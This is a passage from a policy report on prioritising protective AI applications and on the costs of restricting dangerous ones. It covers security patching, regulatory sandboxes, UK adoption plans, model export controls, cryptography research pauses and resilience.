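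Even 629 is only 12 percent of the flaws reported, and users still have to install the patches. But neither count includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude classed 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers classed 51.3 percent that way. Many maintainers are volunteers, so early access can move the bottleneck to people who aren't paid for the extra work.

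Programs that pay people to fix flaws in open-source software may help more. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 of these flaws by October, according to Poireault (2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

OpenAI selects users differently. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February 2026, relaxes some of its models' restrictions for security workers who prove their identity. The program can include a small hospital's security contractor as well as a company like Microsoft. But admitting more users also raises the chance that an attacker will pass as a defender.

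In the earlier example, getting the capability three months before attackers do eliminates the bank's exposure window but shortens the hospital's only from 13 months to 10. If the chance of a successful attack is 2 percent each month, the hospital's risk over its window falls from about 23 percent to about 18 percent.

Preparing the purchase in advance would help the hospital much more. The hospital spends five months getting the money and four choosing a supplier. If a government had already set aside the money and negotiated a contract that any hospital could use, the window would shrink by those nine months, to four. Adding the three-month head start would cut it to one month.

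### Test schemes, safe harbors and shared data

Regulators can shorten the delay with sandboxes, in which companies try products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's FCA opened one for financial companies in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, compared with similar companies that had not entered. This suggests the sandbox reassured investors, but the study did not measure whether customers were better off. The FCA also chose the participants, so they may already have been stronger than the companies that stayed out.

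A sandbox can help only the companies that get in. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that financial firms complain of limited places and scattered guidance, and that smaller firms find the schemes harder to use. The US TEMPO pilot is also limited, to roughly 40 places. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board avoids limiting places by waiving rules for everyone.

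A liability safe harbor protects an organization from some lawsuits if it follows specified practices. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has let companies defend against data-breach claims by showing that they followed a recognized cybersecurity standard. A similar rule could protect a hospital that promptly installs an urgent fix, even if the fix causes an outage.

There is little evidence on whether Ohio's law changed companies' behavior. Galasso and Luo's studies come closest to testing the idea. In them, patents recovered after the narrow exemption for suppliers of implant materials but fell under general caps on damages. A safe harbor should therefore be narrow, and an organization that ignores the required precautions should lose it.

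Shared data helps where no single organization has enough cases, as in the sepsis example. Heidi Williams tested the value of open data in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public genome project did and restricted their use for up to two years. Those genes later led to 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than genes that were public from the start.

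Hospitals cannot simply publish patients' records. One alternative is a secure data environment, in which researchers bring their model to the records and take away only the results. This protects privacy better than copying the records, but someone still has to put different hospitals' data into the same format.

### Britain's sector plans

Britain is trying several of these tools at once. The government appointed eight "AI Champions", one for each priority sector in its industrial strategy, and asked them to write adoption plans. The government published six of the plans on June 8, 2026, and one for financial services on July 14.

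| Sector | Plan | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | June 2026 | Model factories and shared funding for pilots |
| Clean energy | June 2026, interim | Review of AI in electricity networks |
| Creative industries | June 2026 | Training, guidance and lower costs for small firms |
| Digital and technologies | June 2026 | Library of successful uses, and support for entry-level jobs |
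| Life sciences | June 2026 | Computing power and secure access to health data |
| Professional and business services | June 2026 | Security checks and work with regulators |
| Financial services | July 2026 | Clearer rules, shared testing and incident reports |
| Defense | None | None |

In June, techUK, a trade association, saw no sign that a defense plan was coming.

Two proposals in the finance plan would directly support protective uses. Firms would share anonymous reports of AI failures and near misses, so they could learn from one another's mistakes. A qualified assessor would also test widely used AI products once on behalf of many firms. If, for example, 60 banks each spent $100,000 testing the same product and half of that work was identical, one shared $50,000 test could replace $3 million of testing. Each bank would still have to check how the product works on its own systems.

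The AI Champions' plans are independent and do not commit the UK government to anything. In its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the government accepted some of the ideas and announced related programs. It gave £20 million to an alliance on entry-level jobs and offered grants from a £100 million fund for businesses to test British AI products. It also announced an AI Growth Lab, which will advise firms that try AI in real workplaces, starting with legal services. The response describes a proposal to pool medical research data but does not list it among the new programs.

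The UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) includes a dedicated plan for only one of this report's five sectors, finance. Advertising falls within the creative industries, where 51 percent of businesses already use AI, according to the same document. The life sciences plan would help researchers use health service data, but it mainly covers discovering and testing medicines, not how hospitals buy software. Schools have no plan, although a separate program offers AI training to 400,000 students.

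These omissions follow from the policy's purpose. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, mainly for economic growth, so it chose the sectors with the most potential to grow. A policy to put protective uses first would start with organizations that keep little of the benefit of AI or take a long time to buy it, such as hospitals, schools and water companies.

### Choosing which applications to speed up

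Forethought and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have both proposed ways of choosing what to speed up. Forethought favors three kinds of AI application:

- tools that help people foresee problems and judge what is true, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems
- tools that help groups cooperate, such as systems for negotiating agreements or verifying treaties
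- tools against particular dangers, such as screening for dangerous viruses and research on AI safety

Companies will eventually build most valuable applications, so outsiders can rarely speed one up by more than months, or perhaps years if it has little commercial appeal. But a few months can change which of two capabilities arrives first. If AI that can help design a dangerous virus is 20 months away and a reliable system for screening DNA orders is 22 months away, speeding up the screening system by three months would put it in place a month before the threat.

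Forethought suggests building datasets and tests for the chosen tasks now, so that developers can use them as soon as models are good enough. It also wants AI companies to reserve computing power for these applications once AI does much of the research. Anyone can start this work without waiting for others to agree, whereas delaying a dangerous application usually requires broad consent.

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He argues that people live more freely where defense is easier than attack, because they depend less on a powerful authority for protection. He therefore wants to speed up defenses that work without central control, such as better indoor air filters, software mathematically proven to be secure, and systems that let ordinary users add corrections to misleading posts.

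The two proposals overlap, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes its own as a version of defensive acceleration specialized to AI. They differ most over concentrated power. Forethought's list includes tools for monitoring people and enforcing agreements, though Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take control. Buterin considers a defense poor if it gives one authority much more power, even if it works. This difference would matter for surveillance that could prevent a biological weapons attack, since it might save many lives but also entrench a dictatorship.

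Clean air and secure open-source software, two of the defenses Buterin favors, protect many people who never pay for them, so the people who provide them capture only part of the benefit too. He has suggested new ways to fund such public goods, including paying projects after they have proved useful. Like prizes, these payments would leave small developers struggling to fund the work in advance.

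### Objections

A subsidy or prize might merely replace private money if companies would soon build the same applications anyway. The AI Cyber Challenge partly supports this objection. Its finalists had working systems in August 2025, and eight months later Anthropic announced a model that did much of the same work. But the finalists' tools were free and much cheaper to run, so they can reach organizations that could not afford a leading company's model. Forethought responds by recommending applications with weak commercial demand, or ones where even a short lead matters. An outbreak detection network fits that description much better than a note-taking tool, which hospitals already buy.

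Others worry that speeding up any AI application hastens AI in general, including its dangers. Forethought accepts that this can happen and says it should be weighed against the benefit. A negotiation tool might attract a little more investment to AI, but it would also draw skilled people away from building more powerful models, so its overall effect on AI progress is probably small. Automated research is riskier, because a system that can do safety research may also be good at making AI more capable. The objection is therefore strongest against some of the applications Forethought most wants, and weak against paying hospitals to install security fixes.

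Officials may also choose badly. They often know less about a product when they choose it than its users will after a month. Marlow's *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?* concludes that the HITECH subsidies largely failed to bring innovation and efficiency to health care. Public buyers also chose South Korea's AI textbooks and the Los Angeles chatbot, neither of which lasted.

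They can reduce this risk by paying for results. A purchase commitment costs nothing if no product passes the test, and Medicare's ACCESS program pays companies in full only if enough patients improve. But the government still has to choose the right result to pay for. HITECH rewarded the use of electronic health records, and use rose, but hospitals still could not easily exchange them. DARPA rewarded teams for finding planted flaws, and the teams later had to change their systems to find real flaws and write readable reports.

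Officials can also back several candidates at once. Operation Warp Speed supported six main vaccines, and one or two early successes were enough. The Sanofi and GSK vaccine was never authorized in the United States, and Novavax's was authorized only in July 2022. This approach makes sense when a success is worth far more than all the failures cost. A school district cannot afford to pay for six AI tutors to find a good one, so it has to rely on tests that a state or national government runs for many districts.

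## Slowing dangerous uses, and what it costs

Governments can also try to put protective uses first by delaying dangerous ones. But most restrictions also stop people who would have done no harm. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends largely on what people learn or repair in the meantime.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology does damage, some far more than others, and some cannot switch back. Their example of an irreversible choice is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after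 it became clear that they harmed learning.

In this model, society should use the new technology in a sector when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × K

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if it is. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and K is the total value lost if it gets stuck. In the paper's main example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent. Their product is a 0.5 percent chance each year of getting stuck with a harmful technology, so the extra output has to exceed 0.5 percent of K.

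Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimate of how likely a disaster is, and the new technology also improves further relative to the old one. Sectors that could do little damage therefore pass the test first, and the most dangerous ones last. The table applies the formula to two versions of the new technology, assuming the old one improves by 2 percent a year.

| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance of danger, μ | Best share of sectors if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
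|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly. This follows from the assumption that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

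Firms adopt too early in this model because they keep all of the output but bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a sector that would do four units of damage bears two. In that case, 92 percent of sectors would have adopted the slower-growing technology after 30 years, although the best share at that point would be 29 percent.

Sectors can adopt AI in the wrong order as well as at the wrong speed. Suppose AI could do four units of damage on a social media platform, which would bear one of them, and two units in a hospital, which would bear both. It would be better for society if the hospital adopted first, but the platform has less to lose and adopts earlier. Taxing both at the same rate delays both and leaves the order unchanged. To correct the order, the government needs a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that the adopter doesn't bear. If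 that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough, and leaving the others free to adopt it. They see a similar idea in the EU's list of high-risk uses.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

The 40 to 60 years in the table are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent starting estimate by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they advise readers to interpret their conclusions cautiously. Three assumptions matter more than the exact numbers.

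Waiting is justified only if some adopters cannot switch back and the damage is large. If every sector could return to the old technology at once, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement in the new technology justifies faster adoption.

The most important condition is that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, since people can often recognize misuse before a technology is widespread. That is true of some AI risks. For example, a company can test whether a model breaks into computer networks before it has any customers. But such a test could not have shown that students who practiced math with a chatbot would do worse on the exam.

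If nobody learned anything, the estimate would stay at 20 percent. By the same formula, adoption of the slower-growing technology would start only after 37 years and would never pass 70 percent of sectors. Joshua Gans concludes in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that when harms come to light mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if it can be reversed. However, people can learn from use without everyone adopting. The Turkish chatbot experiment revealed the harm with about a thousand students at one school.

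A regulator may not know how developers will learn about a risk. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that work tolerably well in every case, and arrives at a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. The limit caps the damage if the regulator has misjudged how developers learn.

### Three kinds of restriction

Real restrictions are cruder than a tax for each sector. Three from 2026 acted at different points between research and use.

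| Restriction | What it stops | What it blocks by accident | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one use | Products made for that use, or without safeguards against it | Some harmless images that filters refuse | Running an open model at home |
| Limit on access to a model | Every use of the model by people outside the permitted group | Defenders, researchers and ordinary businesses | Using a rival model |
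| Limit on research or publication | New discoveries, or their spread | Repairs that depend on those discoveries | Doing the research elsewhere |

### Banning one use: nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In May 2026, the EU agreed to ban them after an outcry over sexualized images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

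The EU's ban on "nudification" apps can also apply to a general image generator, even if its maker never advertised this use. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The AI Act's fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine turns part of H, the harm to outsiders, into L, the maker's own loss.

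The ban does little harm to legitimate users. A filter may sometimes block a medical illustration or a swimwear advertisement, but the model can still produce almost everything else. Few other dangerous uses are so easy to separate from good ones. A fraudulent email asking for payment can look exactly like a real one, so a law against writing such emails with AI would be hard to enforce with a filter.

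The ban has gaps, though. The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for private purposes, so a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home falls under other laws. The ban also cannot remove image models that people have already downloaded. Although uncontroversial, it did not take effect until December 2, nearly seven months after the agreement. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

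### Limiting access: Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted whole models instead of a particular use. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and they treated its hacking ability as an export risk. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models.

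Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the order applied to foreign nationals, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic shut out all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. The order therefore also cut off users it was not aimed at, including businesses that had built the models into their own products.

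Anthropic objected that competing models already had this ability and that defenders used it every day. The government seems to have accepted part of the second point, because it let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the controls (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Other customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days.

In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* says access went to "a handful of U.S. companies and organizations" that the White House had approved. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model. It complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, RANE (2026) reports.

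Limited release can give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. But a hospital outside the permitted group gets the model no sooner than an attacker does. When officials choose the group, the outcome also depends on how well they choose, and the June decisions drew criticism from right and left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the case against Fable rested on verbal evidence, with no reported expert-led evaluation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, criticizes the government for not publishing the framework it finalized in August and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Stern's study of medical devices suggests that unpublished rules can slow approvals, since approvals sped up once companies knew what evidence to supply.

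A narrower option is to restrict only a model's most dangerous capabilities. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A teacher or an accountant loses nothing from that restriction. However, it works only while the safeguards hold, and doubt about Fable's safeguards set off the June withdrawal.

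### Limiting research: cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, raises the question of whether to restrict discovery itself. Researchers test a cryptographic system by trying to break it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Nobody was using HAWK in production, but the US standards agency NIST was considering it for a new generation of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude needed about 60 hours to find the attack. Publishing it was useful because it exposed a weak design before anyone depended on it.

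Weaknesses in systems that people already use are a harder case. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods.

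Their statement did not mention a pause in research. But *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post based on unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had stopped.

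The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy about particular findings but opposes slowing research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause leaves adversaries free to find the same weaknesses while defenders stop looking. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

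Suppose that a rival country will find a weakness in a form of encryption in 24 months, whatever American companies do, and that organizations need 18 months to replace that encryption once someone warns them.

| American policy | Replacement finished | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness now, warn everyone, keep the method secret | Month 18 | None |
| Find it now and keep its existence secret for a year | Month 30 | 6 months |
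| Stop looking, and learn of it when the rival strikes | Month 42 | 18 months |

Theft would change the first row but not the ranking. If the rival stole the method in month 6, the window would be 12 months, still shorter than 18. Stopping is better only if the rival could not find the weakness without American work, or would find it much later. Goldwasser and the intelligence officials seem to disagree about this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

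The government's actual disclosure was close to the first row. On December 2 the NSA urged a faster move to the new standards without publishing the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But the move cannot protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can read them once it has a working attack.

### Defenses that make aggression safer

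The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could use a first look at new weaknesses for either purpose. The WannaCry attack on English hospitals shows the risk of keeping such weaknesses secret. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had found the flaw behind the attack and used it for spying for years. Microsoft released a fix only after the agency learned that its hacking tool had been stolen. While the flaw stayed secret, every hospital that used Windows was exposed.

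This is one form of the dual-use objection to differential development. Another is Nielsen's point that missile shields can encourage aggression by protecting the attacker from retaliation. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from attacking a neighbor and lose 20 when the neighbor strikes back, so it stays at peace. If AI lets it block three-quarters of the retaliation, its expected loss falls to 5 and the attack becomes worthwhile. The neighbor, seeing the defense being built, may strike before it is finished.

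Defenses can also protect the wrong people. Making AI models harder to manipulate keeps criminals from misusing them, but it also keeps dissidents from disabling a dictator's surveillance system.

The objection that defenses can make it safer to attack is strongest when only one side has the defense. A vaccine could make a biological weapon usable if only the attacker's soldiers have received it, but vaccinating everyone would make the weapon pointless. A published software fix protects a country's neighbor as much as the country that wrote it, so neither can attack more safely. Governments that want to favor protective uses can ask whether potential victims will get the protection too. Potential victims usually benefit from indoor air filters, open-source security tools and outbreak warnings, but usually not from an attacker's missile shield.

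### Leakage

Climate economists call it leakage when one country restricts pollution and the pollution moves abroad. AI restrictions leak in a similar way, and attackers were already using cheap open-weight models in the autumn of 2026. Anyone can download such a model's numerical parameters and run it, and its maker cannot withdraw it, so access limits like those of June work only on models that companies run on their own computers.

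Criminals are also more likely than legitimate users to switch to an open model. Suppose a restriction cuts off 1,000 criminals and 100,000 other people. Seven in ten of the criminals switch, but only two in ten of the others do, because their employers forbid it or the open model is harder to use. The restriction stops 300 criminals and leaves 80,000 other people without the tool. If each of those people loses $100, the total loss is $8 million, so the restriction is worthwhile only if the criminals it stops would have done more than about $27,000 of harm each, on average. That much harm is plausible for ransomware gangs but not for students who cheat on essays.

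Restrictions also have a commercial cost when business shifts to other countries. RANE warns that US limits on frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. But the risk of theft is a reason for limits, since American research can also help a rival if the laboratory cannot protect it.

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s, but programmers abroad wrote their own. The restrictions also did lasting damage, because American companies built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers, and web software continued to support them long after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force more than a quarter of secure websites to use the old weak keys.

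Restrictions can still help. Switching to another model takes time, open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, and a delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. But if open models match a restricted capability after six months, the restriction can give defenders at most six months.

### The cost of delay in medicine

Delay can also lead to deaths. In a Taiwanese trial published in 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues tested software that reads a patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and alerts the doctor if the patient seems likely to die soon. They randomly assigned nearly 16,000 hospital patients to a group with alerts or a group without them. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group.

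That is seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. In a health system with 100,000 such patients a year, a one-year delay would lead to about 700 more deaths if the tool worked equally well there. The statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice as big.

Delay might still save lives on balance. Suppose a year of further testing had a 10 percent chance of revealing a hidden flaw in time. To justify 700 deaths from the delay, the flaw would otherwise have to kill more than 7,000 people. A flaw would be unlikely to kill that many if hospitals checked the results and switched off a bad tool promptly, but the history of Epic's sepsis model suggests that they may not. Monitoring after release can therefore replace some of the delay before it, provided somebody does it.

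A restriction aimed at hackers could delay a tool like this one if the tool ran on a general model that the government withdrew, whereas a ban on nudification apps could not delay it.

### Ordinary friction and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments need to do much to slow AI down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that institutions already limit how fast AI spreads where mistakes are serious. Once a model exists, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change their routines, which can take decades. The slow adoption of diagnostic tools in hospitals and the shallow use of AI in most businesses both fit this account well.

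They also oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and make everyone depend on a few companies' security. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places where attacks do damage. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the email service that receives the message can check the sender and links, whichever model wrote it.

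The case for resilience is a good argument against most access limits. Britain's cyber agency found that ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and such practice also protects against attacks that use open or foreign models. Resilience also puts little burden on legitimate users, whereas the June withdrawal cut all of them off.

The claim about friction is weaker. GenAI.mil gained more than a million users within about six months of opening, as Pentagon leaders pushed officials to remove the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to slow adoption. Most of that use is office work, so it does not show that the military is adopting AI equally fast for its gravest decisions, but it does show that a determined leader can remove friction. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that their analysis excludes military AI, but this leaves out one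 of the sectors where errors matter most.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied to them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). One of its objections is that professionals in high-stakes jobs don't wait for their institutions before using AI, and the British family doctors who asked chatbots for possible diagnoses are an example. The group also expects future AI systems to do much of the adapting to new jobs themselves, which would remove some of the delay that earlier technologies faced. There is little evidence of this so far in hospitals or schools.

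Friction also holds back a hospital that wants to install a security fix, but not a criminal who wants to exploit the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor's two main claims therefore conflict, because resilience requires hospitals, schools and water companies to adopt protections quickly, and these are among the organizations that friction slows most. Resilience also works poorly against dangers such as an engineered pathogen, where a single user could do enormous harm before anyone could respond. For the few capabilities that pose such dangers, limits on access or publication can be worthwhile even if they are imperfect, as long as someone uses the extra time to prepare.
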